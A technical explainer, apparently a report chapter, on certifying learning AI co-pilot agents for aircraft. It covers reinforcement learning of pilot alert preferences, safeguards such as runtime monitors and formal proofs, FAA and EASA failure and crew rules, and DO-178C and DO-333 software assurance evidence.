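In the 2025 experiments by Ganeriwala and colleagues, the agent received a reward of +1 when its decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 when it did not. With the default settings and a starting value of 0, ten matching warnings raise Q to 0.97, and two rejections in a row then lower it to −0.03. An agent that keeps learning in flight could therefore lose an established preference if a busy pilot pressed the wrong button twice in a row.

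A script played the pilot in these experiments and never pressed the wrong button. The learning trials used random errors. In the test trials, the error rose step by step until it reached the level at which the agent must always warn.

#### Fifty trials and no clear place to stop

Neogi and colleagues describe in their 2025 review how the Collins-led team decided when to end the training. The team ran 50 trials with a scripted pilot and tracked the agent's learned values for giving and withholding an alert. After about 35 trials, the value for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the value for withholding one near −1.60.

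With a single reward of +1 or −1 per trial, the formula above would keep these values between −1 and 1. They fall outside that range, so either several rewards were added together or the rewards were larger. According to the review, each learning policy the team tried changed the size of the reward.

Stable numbers do not always mean stable behaviour. Under a Boltzmann policy, one of those the team tried, the agent chooses at random with the probability

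P(warn) = e^(Q_warn/T) / (e^(Q_warn/T) + e^(Q_silent/T)).

The temperature T controls how much the agent experiments. If speaking has a value of 1.70 and staying silent has a value of −1.60 in the same situation, the agent stays silent about once in 28 times when T is 1, and about once in 540,000 times when T is 0.25. An engineer who records the trained values must therefore also record the selection policy and the temperature, or set the agent to always choose the action with the higher value.

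The results were sensitive to the starting values. Other stopping rules could also have produced different thresholds, and Neogi and colleagues call the decision to end training "more an art than a science". Both effects are to be expected, because once the agent prefers to warn, it rarely tries silence, so its value for silence changes little after that.

The team also found that the agent gave fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight. But this requires more training. Three sensors with two learnable levels each make six situations, and learning these separately for three phases of flight would make 18. If each needed 35 trials, the pilot would have to judge 630 decisions.

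#### Which pilot did the agent learn from?

The 2025 paper seems inconsistent about what the agent was supposed to learn. A table gives the pilot's preferences for each sensor at two intermediate error levels, but in the description of the experiment, a scripted pilot expects a warning whenever the error is at level 2 or above (a value of at least 9).

| Sensor and error level | Preference in the paper's table | Preference of the scripted pilot |
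|---|---|---|
| GPS, level 1 | Warn | Do not warn |
| GPS, level 2 | Do not warn | Warn |
| Laser, level 1 | Warn | Do not warn |
| Laser, level 2 | Warn | Warn |
| Inertial, level 1 | Do not warn | Do not warn |
| Inertial, level 2 | Do not warn | Warn |

The two agree in only two of the six cases. The GPS preferences in the table are also odd, because a real pilot would hardly want to hear about a small error but not a larger one.

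The learned scores do not resolve the discrepancy between the script and the table. The score for warning about low laser errors is −1.00, which fits the script but not the table. The score for warning about low inertial errors is 0.95, which fits neither, if "low" means level 1. The table may describe a separate experiment with a different script for each sensor, but the paper mentions no such experiment. Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the agent successfully adapted to the pilot's preferences. Their results show that the scores changed with feedback, but a reader cannot check whether the agent learned the right preferences without knowing which ones it was taught.

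### Limits on what the agent may learn

The design confines learning to the middle of the error scale.

| Error range | Agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never warns |
| Level 1 and level 2 | Learns whether to warn, separately for each sensor |
| Safety | Always warns |

This division is sensible because the pilot's feedback can never switch off the most important warnings. The display also shows the pilot what the agent has learned, using a bar with red sections for errors that will cause a warning and green sections for those that will not.

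An engineer can enforce the limits with Soar's ordinary preferences. If a fixed rule prohibits silence in the safety range, Soar removes that operator before comparing learned scores, so the agent cannot choose silence however high its score is. The rule gives less protection against chunking. If a chunk marked silence as *required*, the two preferences would conflict and cause an impasse, and the pilot would not get the warning. Engineers should therefore switch off chunking in an agent with such limits, or check every new chunk.

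The researchers wrote the two fixed ranges into their architecture model as guarantees. A sensor must count as reliable if its error is in the normal range and unreliable if its error is in the safety range. The model does not represent the learning calculation, so the guarantees hold whatever the agent learns about errors between the two ranges.

But that freedom weakens the team property about unreliable sensors, which depends on the agent's own judgement of which sensors are unreliable. If the agent learns to accept level-2 errors from the GPS, the GPS no longer counts as unreliable at that level and the property holds trivially. The pilot gets no alert, and the aircraft keeps using a position that the agent would previously have questioned. The silent-pilot counterexample arose at these same two levels, so errors at those levels are not always harmless.

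The feedback is also ambiguous. A pilot may reject an alert because the error is too small to matter, or because the GPS is right and the other sensors are wrong. The agent receives −1 in both cases, although only the first reason is relevant to future alerts. A second button, such as "sensor is correct", would let the pilot indicate which reason applies.

Limits on learning provide only part of the assurance that such an agent needs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which studies a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, argues that constraints during learning do not provide systematic assurance across the whole life cycle. It therefore adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about supervised learning, to reinforcement learning. Such an argument for the alert agent would have to justify the boundaries between the ranges,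 which the proofs take as given.

### Three safeguards for the take-off agent

Suppose the take-off agent may also learn from its captain. In this illustrative version, V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4.5 knots a second. The agent has an extra callout, "engine failure", which reports the failure without calling for a stop.

| Speed when the failure appears | Callout |
|---|---|
| 80 knots to below 131 knots | Always "abandon" |
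| 131 knots to below 133 knots | Learned: "abandon" or "engine failure" |
| 133 knots or more, before the "V1" callout | Always "engine failure" |

The aircraft reaches the lower limit, 131 knots, two seconds before V1, and by the FAA's figures it can still clear the end of the runway if the crew continues the take-off from there. The upper limit leaves the pilot time to begin stopping by V1. The aircraft passes from one limit to the other in less than half a second, so the agent can safely learn very little here.

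The agent would also have to learn in a simulator. Crews reject about one take-off in 3,000 for any reason, so collecting 35 examples from real flights would require more than 100,000 take-offs.

#### Learn on the ground and verify before use

The undated poster *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* outlines a process for checking an agent that learns. The researchers represent a checklist as a graph, and a Soar agent learns the best path through it. They formally verify the new rules before a second agent uses them online.

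This check catches harmful chunks and numbers, provided that the properties cover them and the translator can represent them. It works only if learning stops afterwards. Restarting the agent does not undo later learning, because Soar keeps the learned values when the user reinitialises it. The operator has to load the exact rules and values that passed.

Rule-based agents are easier to check repeatedly as they learn. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* describes repeated verification of neural networks inside a learning loop as computationally infeasible, and instead verifies a restricted class of symbolic policies. Even so, a 21-second check, like the one for the lost-link agent, is fast enough to run between flights but too slow to run between two callouts.

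#### Prove the properties for every learnable value

The engineer can have the model allow either callout, "abandon" or "engine failure", whenever the speed is at least 131 knots and below 133, instead of translating the learned numbers. The checker then explores both callouts at every reading. If the safety properties hold, they hold for every value the agent could learn, so the agent can keep learning in service.

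This proof covers changes in numbers but not new rules. It also cannot show that the agent learns what the captain wants, because the model includes agents that learn the opposite.

Neogi and colleagues do not report whether the Collins-led team's proofs for the learning version of the air-taxi agent covered only the trained values or every possible value. If the proofs covered only the trained values, the team has to repeat them after more training. Ganeriwala and colleagues cite a later framework that automatically translates a Soar agent's rules and reinforcement learning into nuXmv.

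#### Enforce the limits in flight

A small monitor can sit between the agent and the speech synthesiser and block the call "abandon" at 134 knots or more. The agent makes its permitted calls at 133.9 knots or below, so the monitor never blocks them. If the monitor's speed reading is 0.2 seconds old and the pilot takes a second to act, the first stopping action still comes by 139.4 knots.

The monitor works regardless of how the agent chose its call, and it is simple enough to check exhaustively. But if it blocks a call, it should announce "engine failure" itself, because otherwise the captain will hear nothing about the engine. It also needs its own source of airspeed data, since a frozen indicator would otherwise give both the monitor and the agent a wrong reading.

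#### Which changes each safeguard catches

The table assumes that all learning comes before the check on the ground.

| Learned change | Verify before use | Prove for every value | Enforce in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 131 to below 133 knots, the agent comes to prefer "engine failure" | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| A chunk proposes "abandon" after any engine failure, whatever the speed | Catches it | Misses it | Blocks the call from 134 knots |
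| The value for waiting overtakes the value for "V1", so the agent stays silent | Catches it | Catches it during design | Helps only if the monitor can call "V1" itself |
| The agent uses one captain's preferences with another captain | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The silent agent could arise if the designer let reinforcement learning rank the waiting operator along with the callouts. Marking the waiting operator as "worst", as in the earlier waiting-counter design, prevents this.

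For this agent, the best combination is to switch off chunking in flight, prove the properties for every learnable value and add the monitor in case the model is wrong. These measures don't prevent the mix-up between captains, because both callouts are safe in the learned range, so no safety property distinguishes them. A captain who expects "abandon" at 132 knots and hears "engine failure" may hesitate, with less than two seconds left before V1. The crew would need to confirm before take-off whose preferences the agent has loaded, or the designer could give every captain the same callout so that the agent doesn't have to learn it.

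## What the certification rules ask about crew, failures and responsibility

Before a new type of civil aircraft can enter service, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the applicable safety rules. The manufacturer and the aviation authority first agree on a list of those rules, called the certification basis. The manufacturer then shows compliance system by system. In the US, the rules for large aeroplanes are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) equivalent, CS-25, uses the same section numbers.

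A type certificate covers the aircraft but not its pilots, who earn their licences separately. Operating rules determine how many pilots an airline must put on board. A co-pilot agent is equipment that does a pilot's work, so it raises questions under both the rules for aircraft and the rules for pilots.

### How often a failure may happen

Section 25.1309 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Equipment, systems, and installations*, requires the worst failures to be the rarest. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA gives approximate probabilities for the classes of severity.

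| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | 1 in a billion |

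A catastrophic condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems. It then assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the accident rate allowed for systems equally among them. An agent that can call for a stop at the wrong moment adds another such condition.

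For a failure that matters only during one phase of flight, such as take-off, the limit applies per flight. The manufacturer therefore can't reduce the calculated risk of a 40-second take-off roll by averaging it over hours of cruise.

The FAA gave the US rule its present form in August 2024, through the final rule *System Safety Assessments*. Europe had adopted the corresponding changes in October 2003, according to an extract from the final rule in a database kept by NIST, the US standards institute.

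### Equipment that the crew can understand

Section 25.1302 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, covers equipment that the crew uses from their normal seats. The US adopted it to reduce crew errors caused by poor design and to help crews notice and manage the errors they still make, according to the Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*.

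EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains the European version. Controls and information must be clear, and the crew must be able to use them as quickly as the task demands. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The US text uses the same words about behaviour.

These requirements affect the agent's design. An agent that has learned one captain's preferences may be unpredictable to the next. Entering a V1 that is 10 knots too high is an ordinary mistake, and the design should help the crew catch it. For example, the agent could check the entry against the aircraft's weight and the runway length, and alert the crew to any mismatch before take-off.

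### Why an airliner still needs two pilots

Section 25.1523 requires the manufacturer to establish the smallest crew that can operate the aeroplane safely. The criteria, in Appendix D to part 25 of the Code of Federal Regulations, include the workload from communications and navigation, the extra work in an emergency, and how far automation can isolate a failure without help from the crew. Where the operating rules require at least two pilots, the manufacturer also has to consider what happens if one becomes incapacitated.

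The operating rules are separate from the certification rules. As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations required US airlines to carry at least two pilots, one of them in command, and never fewer than the aeroplane's certified minimum. Replacing the second pilot with an agent on an airliner certified for two would therefore require changing both the operating rule and the certified minimum, because either requirement alone would keep two pilots aboard.

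Smaller operators can sometimes fly with one pilot. *Composition of flight crew* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a second in command on charter and commuter flights if the aircraft has ten or more passenger seats. That requirement doesn't apply to an air taxi with nine seats, although other rules may still call for a second pilot.

On a US airliner, the agent can currently only assist two human pilots. The designers have to decide whether the agent or the human pilot monitoring makes each callout, because two voices calling "V1" a quarter of a second apart would be worse than one.

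Incapacitation would be a serious obstacle to using the take-off agent with a single pilot. If that pilot collapsed at 120 knots, a human second pilot could take control, whereas the agent could call for a stop but has no authority over the brakes or thrust levers.

### A failure assessment for three wrong calls

The analysis often follows ARP4761A, a guideline that the standards body SAE International published in 2023. It begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which analysts list the ways each function can fail, describe the expected crew response, and judge the effect on the aircraft, the crew and the other people on board. Neogi and colleagues explain that a separate human-factors team supplies the analysis of the crew.

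Under the FAA's guidance, an applicant may count on a crew response only after verifying that the aircraft gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time, without exceptional skill or strength. The applicant then treats the response as successful in the analysis. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error, so an estimate such as the earlier illustrative "one late stop in every 60 calls" has no obvious place in the assessment.

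In this illustrative assessment, V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4.5 knots a second, and the agent should call "abandon" only for a failure that appears below about 133 knots.

| Wrong call | Main effect | Crew response that may count | Severity | Highest probability per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "abandon" after an engine failure | The crew loses a warning | The pilot notices the failure and decides what to do | Major (the FAA's default) | 1 in 100,000 |
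| False "abandon" below V1 | An unnecessary high-speed stop | The pilot stops on the runway | Major (judgement) | 1 in 100,000 |
| False "abandon" above V1 | A stop that may need more runway than is left | None (judgement) | Catastrophic (judgement) | 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

#### The missed call

The FAA advises applicants to classify the loss of a failure warning as major unless they can show otherwise. This includes the agent failing to announce an engine failure. An applicant might argue for "minor" if the aircraft has its own engine-failure warning, or might have to accept a classification more severe than "major" if it doesn't.

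In the credited response, the pilot feels the aircraft swing to one side, looks at the engine instruments and decides whether to stop. Crediting this response is easier to justify at 100 knots, almost nine seconds before V1, than at 130 knots, with about two seconds left. It also becomes harder to justify if pilots get used to waiting for the agent.

Suppose the assessor rejects that credit and treats an unannounced engine failure as catastrophic. The engine failure and the agent's silence together may then occur no more than once in a billion flights. The FAA accepts a figure of 7 in a million flights for rejected take-offs near V1. This counts stops for every cause and leaves out crews who continued, so it is only a rough stand-in for engine failures at that speed. On that figure, the agent may be silent on at most one flight in 7,000:

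10⁻⁹ / (7 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

The limit for a major failure, one in 100,000, is comfortably stricter. But this assumes that someone discovers a broken agent promptly. If the wire that carries the engine data breaks, nobody may notice until an engine fails. At an illustrative rate of one break per million hours, a wire that nobody tests for 1,000 hours has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken. The probability of both a broken wire and an engine failure is then about 7 in a billion, seven times the limit of one in a billion. Testing the wire before every take-off solves the problem.

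This arithmetic works only for parts that break at random. If an engineer leaves out the engine-failure rule, the agent will be silent after every engine failure. For such errors, the FAA's guidance relies on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes that must be more rigorous where the consequences are worse.

#### The false call below V1

If the agent calls "abandon" at 120 knots although both engines are healthy, the pilot has no time to investigate and so is expected to obey. The first stopping action then comes at about 125 knots. The aircraft should stop on the runway, perhaps with hot brakes, a burst tyre and a few minor injuries, an outcome consistent with the "major" classification.

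Accident statistics suggest that this judgement is reasonable but leaves little margin. In the FAA's older figures, at most 44 of the 97 overruns came from stops begun at or below V1, and there were perhaps 35,000 rejected take-offs at more than 80 knots. Very roughly, one such stop in 1,000 ended off the runway. An agent that made one false call per 100,000 flights would cause an overrun about once in 100 million flights. "Major" is defensible if fewer than a tenth of those overruns would kill several people.

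A better reason for a stricter limit is that, at one false call per 100,000 flights (10 per million), false calls near V1 could outnumber genuine rejected take-offs at that speed, which occur about 7 times per million flights. A captain who heard "abandon" would then have more reason to doubt the call than to obey it. With the limit for a *hazardous* failure, one in 10 million, genuine stops would outnumber false calls by about 70 to 1. The severity alone doesn't require this limit, but the agent would be of little use without it.

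#### The false call above V1

At 145 knots, an unnecessary stop is less likely because the pilot has already taken a hand off the thrust levers and continuing is the normal course. But training has taught the pilot to act on the word "abandon" within a second, and nothing in the cockpit marks the call as false, so an assessor should give no credit for the pilot ignoring it. Although some overruns hurt nobody, "catastrophic" is the cautious classification because the worst ones destroy the aircraft.

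The agent can't meet this requirement alone, because a single fault in its computer could produce the wrong word. The monitor described earlier, which blocks "abandon" at 134 knots or more, provides a second line of defence. If the agent and the monitor fail independently, each may fail dangerously about once in 32,000 flights, since

(3.2 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁹.

Independence is difficult to achieve. The agent and the monitor both depend on the V1 that the captain enters, even if they have separate airspeed sensors. If the captain enters 150 knots instead of 140, the agent's limit moves up to 143 knots and the monitor's to 144, and the agent may call for a stop above the true V1 even though every component is working. The FAA's list of common causes includes errors by the flight crew, so the assessment has to cover this case. An independent check of the entered V1 would address it.

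A late call caused by the agent's reaction time also falls under 25.1309, but as an error in the requirements. The applicant has to correct the speed limit in the rule, regardless of how likely an engine is to fail at the critical moment.

### Why a teammate fits the rules poorly

Neogi and colleagues point out that the rules on crew equipment implicitly assume that the aircraft is a tool and the pilots are responsible for its safe operation. ARP4761A makes the same assumption when it calls for the expected crew response. For a co-pilot agent, the boundary between equipment and crew is unclear.

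In the engine-failure assessment for an existing airliner, the analysts may have assumed that the pilot monitoring will notice the failure and call it out. If an agent takes over the call, the call becomes a function that can fail, and its failure has a severity and a probability limit. The manufacturer would have to reopen every assessment that relied on the second pilot for a task the agent now performs.

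The change also means that the agent must meet a stricter standard than the human pilot. Even if the 300 simulator trials described earlier produced no late response, as many as one response in 100 could still be late. The analysis may nevertheless count the human response as successful, while the agent has to show failure rates of one in 100,000 or better. This leniency is partly justified, because human pilots can handle situations that nobody listed in the analysis. But it means the assessment can't show whether an agent performs a callout more reliably than the person it replaces.

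The pilot's right to overrule the agent satisfies the wording of 25.1302, but it is another weak point because the pilot has perhaps a second to use it.

Section 25.1309 requires the aircraft to alert the crew to unsafe conditions in time for them to act, but the FAA allows designers to suppress alerts in critical phases such as take-off if knowing about the condition or acting on it would be more dangerous than not knowing. The agent's "engine failure" announcement just below V1 therefore needs its own justification, because it interrupts the pilot when other systems' alerts may be deliberately suppressed.

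### Assumptions about pilots after the 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment had assumed pilots would respond in a way that three crews did not. After the two accidents, aviation authorities asked two SAE committees, S-18 and G-10, to improve how safety assessments incorporate such assumptions. S-18 deals with development assurance and G-10 with human factors.

In 2025, according to Neogi and colleagues, manufacturers checked their assumptions about crews by their own internal methods, sometimes with pilots in a simulator. The industry had no well-established consensus document on how to validate these assumptions or how much evidence was enough. A subcommittee, S-18H, had begun drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety engineers should work together, starting with the functional hazard assessment. Its report AIR7127, *Human Considerations in Functional Hazard Assessments*,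 was a 2024 draft.

Two other changes are further along. In a 2020 law, the US Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times to them, and the 2024 guidance on 25.1309 implements that instruction. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) also published a method for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew HEA* (2024). Companies may use it alongside their own methods, but it does not cover errors observed in tests.

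The important assumption for the take-off agent is that a pilot acts on "abandon" within one second. An applicant can document that figure and submit simulator results, but there is no industry-wide standard for how surprising the failure must be, how many pilots must take part, or how many late responses are too many. The applicant should agree on these points with the authority before running the trials, because a disagreement afterwards could make the results useless.

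### The case against smaller crews

The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, opposes reduced crews in *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that each can rest, and the union argues that single-pilot operations would remove that rest and could lead to incapacitation. It also interprets the FAA's guidance on 25.1523 to mean that the agency is wary of single-pilot airline flights.

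The union has an interest in keeping pilots employed, but its argument about rest is sound for long flights with one pilot. The argument is weaker for an agent on a one-hour flight, or for an airline that keeps two pilots for take-off and landing and leaves one alone only in cruise. In that second case, the take-off agent would not replace anyone, and the question would be whether a different agent can support the lone pilot in cruise and wake the other in time.

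Neogi and colleagues object more generally that advanced automation may help a single pilot, who still lacks a human colleague and the established practices of crew coordination. They suggest introducing new human-machine teams in stages, beginning with work in which the public benefit justifies more risk, such as fighting wildfires or providing hurricane relief. Small drones have followed a similar path, with the FAA using case-by-case waivers to approve flights in which each operator supervises several drones.

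None of this evidence directly compares two-pilot crews with single pilots assisted by a co-pilot agent. Without that comparison, the union can't show how much safety would be lost by replacing the second pilot with an agent, and a manufacturer can't show that the agent makes up for the loss.

### Showing that an agent decides as a pilot should

The manufacturer of a crewed aircraft does not have to certify the pilot, because it can assume that a qualified crew will fly it. If software makes the decisions instead, someone has to show that those decisions are as safe as a pilot's. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues in Liverpool proposed using model checking to prove that the software follows the Rules of the Air, the UK regulations that pilots have to obey (*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*).

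They chose three rules from a text of about 15,000 words:

- turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on and there is a danger of collision;
- make all turns to the left near an airfield, unless told otherwise;
- do not taxi without permission.

They then checked two versions of an agent for an uncrewed aircraft. A simple version, written for the model checker Spin, satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. The second version had 44 plans written in Gwendolen, a language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals, and its checks took minutes to hours. When they deliberately removed the priority of collision avoidance over ordinary navigation, the checker found that the agent would start to turn right and then turn left.

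The researchers also modelled airmanship, a pilot's judgement about when to depart from a rule. If the approaching aircraft begins to turn to its own left, turning right increases the danger. They gave the agent plans for this case and rewrote the rule to make the agent's turn depend on what it believes the other aircraft intends. The new agent satisfied the new rule.

This is sensible flying, but certification should not be done in this order. If engineers may rewrite a rule to suit the agent's behaviour, a proof that the agent follows the rule shows little about whether the behaviour is acceptable. Pilots and the authority should agree on the exceptions first. The rules also need to be checked for consistency. In the published Gwendolen version, the airfield rule has no exception for an approaching aircraft. The agent can therefore satisfy both the head-on rule and the airfield rule only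 if it never believes that it has to avoid an aircraft and make an ordinary turn near an airfield at the same time.

#### The proposal against today's rules

Section 25.1309 is the hardest test, because the Gwendolen properties concern what the agent *believes*. An agent that fails to detect an approaching aircraft still obeys the rule, so its correct decisions must be backed by reliable sensors. The longer version of the study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, adds a sensor that recognises a head-on aircraft 95 percent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that such an encounter happens once in 10,000 flight hours and that the agent gets only one chance to detect the other aircraft. It then fails to turn once in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

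The proposal does better under section 25.1302. A proof that the agent always follows a rule known to the crew is good evidence that its behaviour is predictable. Each airmanship exception weakens this evidence a little, since the crew has to know the exception and guess what the agent believes.

The airline rule requires two human pilots, however well the software makes decisions. The criteria for the minimum crew also cover workload and incapacitation, which the Rules of the Air do not address.

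Webster and colleagues treat compliance with the Rules of the Air as only one piece of evidence, and they assume that ordinary software verification has already shown that the real program matches the model. Within those limits, their method suits the take-off agent well, because the engine-failure procedure is shorter and more precise than the Rules of the Air. An engineer can prove that the agent calls "abandon" only after it detects an engine failure below the speed limit. The FAA's exception for an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly is harder to formalize, because the agent has no sensor for that condition, so the decision has to stay with the captain.

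## What counts as certification evidence for the agent's software

Development assurance has to catch design errors, such as a wrong speed in a Soar rule. Industry standards describe the process and the evidence it should produce.

Neogi and colleagues describe how the standards fit together. ARP4754B, from SAE, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Developers use it with the hazard analysis in ARP4761A to produce requirements, which they allocate to software or hardware. DO-178C covers the software, and DO-254 covers the electronic hardware. RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C.

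### One requirement from the aircraft to the code

The requirement is that the agent never calls "abandon" above V1. In the earlier illustrative numbers, V1 is 140 knots, the agent's limit for the call is 133 knots (V1 − 7), and the separate monitor blocks the call at 134 knots (V1 − 6) and above.

| Step | What the developers write | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft function | The agent advises the pilot to stop after an engine failure | A hazard assessment that gives each wrong call a severity |
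| System requirement | If the pilot acts within one second of "abandon", the first stopping action comes at or below V1 | Reasons to believe the requirement is right and complete, including pilot data for the one second |
| Allocation to parts | The agent calls only on a reading below V1 − 7, and the monitor blocks the word from V1 − 6 | An assurance level for each part and an analysis of what the parts share |
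| High-level software requirement | "Abandon" reaches the output only after a valid engine-failure signal and a valid airspeed from 80 knots to below V1 − 7 | A review or analysis showing that the requirement is precise, testable and consistent with the system requirement |
| Detailed requirement and source code | The Soar rules that propose and make the call | A link from each rule to a requirement, and evidence that the rule meets it |
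| Running program | The rules and the Soar engine on the flight computer | Tests on that computer, a measure of what the tests covered, and limits on running time and memory |

The first three steps fall under ARP4754B and the rest under DO-178C.

The links must run in both directions, from each requirement down to the code that implements it and from each piece of code up to the reason it exists. The take-off agent's waiting counter fails the upward check because nothing in the airline's handbook calls for a counter. DO-178C treats such an addition as a *derived requirement*, which the developers must report to the people who assess safety. One of those assessors might well have asked what happens when the counter reaches its largest value.

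### How severity sets the amount of work

The severity of a failure determines the assurance level of the software that could cause it. The counts below are the numbers of DO-178C objectives the developers must satisfy.

| Severity | Level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome of its decision by itself |
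| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | No set amount |

If the agent alone could cause a false "abandon" above V1, its software would need level A, because the previous section rated that failure as catastrophic. But ARP4754B allows a lower level where two independent parts must both go wrong to cause the failure. For a catastrophic failure, the developers may put one part at level A and the other no lower than level C, or both at level B.

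The first option suits the take-off agent. The monitor only compares a speed with a limit, so it is small enough to develop to level A. The agent, with its much larger Soar engine, can then be developed to level C. That level also matches the agent's other failures, since the assessment rated a missed call and a false call below V1 as major. The plan still needs the independent check of the entered V1.

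### Testing the rules as well as the engine

DO-178C assumes that a program's logic is in its source code. In a Soar agent, most of the logic is in a file of rules that the engine reads. A tester could reach 100 percent statement coverage of the engine using only normal take-offs, without testing the most dangerous rule, "abandon", because it never fires in them.

DO-178C allows separate data files, which it calls parameter data items. Soar rules contain conditions and actions, so it is safer to treat them as code and measure their coverage too than to classify them as parameter data items. At level C, the closest equivalent to statement coverage is to make every rule fire at least once.

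At level A, each condition must be shown to matter by itself. With its limit lowered to 133, the propose rule for "abandon" has four conditions, and five tests are enough:

| Last callout | Engine | Airspeed | Does the rule propose "abandon"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80 knots" | Failed | 110 | Yes |
| None | Failed | 110 | No |
| "80 knots" | Healthy | 110 | No |
| "80 knots" | Failed | 79 | No |
| "80 knots" | Failed | 133 | No |

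The fourth test looks artificial, but a gust just after the 80-knot callout could produce it.

DO-178C also requires tests with abnormal inputs. If the crew never entered V1, a Soar rule that compares the airspeed with V1 doesn't match. The agent then stays silent after an engine failure, and the program reports no error. The tests should include this case, and the requirements should state what the agent does instead.

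### What formal analysis may replace

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, which are mathematical analyses of software, including model checking. RTCA published both documents in December 2011. Before then, an applicant who wanted credit for a proof had to justify it as an alternative method. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a NASA-sponsored study, explains that DO-333 removes the need for that justification.

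An applicant may use formal analysis in place of many reviews of requirements and code, and some tests. For instance, it can show that a set of requirements is consistent or that the detailed design meets the higher-level requirements. *Practical Uses of Formal Methods in Development of Airborne Software* (2016) suggests that replacing conventional tests could cut the cost of verification. But some tests on the flight computer are always necessary, because a proof about a program cannot reveal a fault in the chip or its connections.

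In return, the applicant has to meet several conditions. The notation needs a mathematically defined meaning. The method must be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must describe and justify every assumption. If the applicant analyses a model of the software, the model must include every behaviour of the software that could violate the property.

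The published take-off proofs would only partly meet these conditions. Timed automata have a defined meaning, but Soar's rules do not. Uppaal's search method has a solid theoretical basis, but the air-brake error in the 2021 study produced false proofs without any fault in the checker. The airspeed model needs to be justified with flight data, and the proofs fail the last condition because of the missing ties and substates.

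To replace tests of the running program with a proof, the applicant also has to show that what is true of the source code is still true of the machine code, usually by tracing one to the other. A Soar rule has no machine code of its own to trace to, because the engine turns the rules into a matching network in memory when it loads them. A sensible applicant would therefore claim only that the proof shows the rules meet the high-level requirement, and would keep the tests.

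#### NASA's worked examples

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* grew out of a study that NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to help applicants and authorities use the supplement. Cofer and Miller (2014), in *DO-333 Certification Case Studies*, apply three classes of formal method to a flight guidance system with two channels:

- theorem proving, in which a person guides the computer through a proof;
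- model checking;
- abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on the values that a program's variables can take.

Three formal methods would be useful for the take-off agent. Model checking could verify the order and speed of the callouts. Abstract interpretation could show that a counter in the real code never overflows. Theorem proving suits the translator, since a proof can cover every set of rules it might receive.

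Jennifer Davis, who later led the air-taxi project, completed the proofs for the theorem-proving example, according to the biographies published with *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*. The co-pilot research team therefore knew what certification demands. But the flight guidance example was easier in one respect, because it had no interpreter like Soar between the logic and the machine.

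### Which tools need qualification

If a tool does a job that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output, the applicant has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be relied on for that job. DO-330 describes how. The effort required depends on what a fault in the tool could do and is graded from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5.

| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
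|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the flying software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and the applicant uses the result to drop or reduce other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only automates a check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

#### The Soar translator

The published translators produce models for a checker, so a faulty translator can hide an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft. For a level C agent, that means tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5). The applicant specifies what the translator has to do, including which parts of Soar it supports, and tests it against that specification. The tests would include rules that tie, delete a value or depend on missing data, and the 2018 translator would fail some of them.

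The applicant can avoid qualifying the translation tool by having someone check every translated rule by hand, which is realistic for 15 rules. EASA (2026) similarly says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. A language model could therefore draft the translation if an engineer or a qualified tool checks all of it.

#### The model checker

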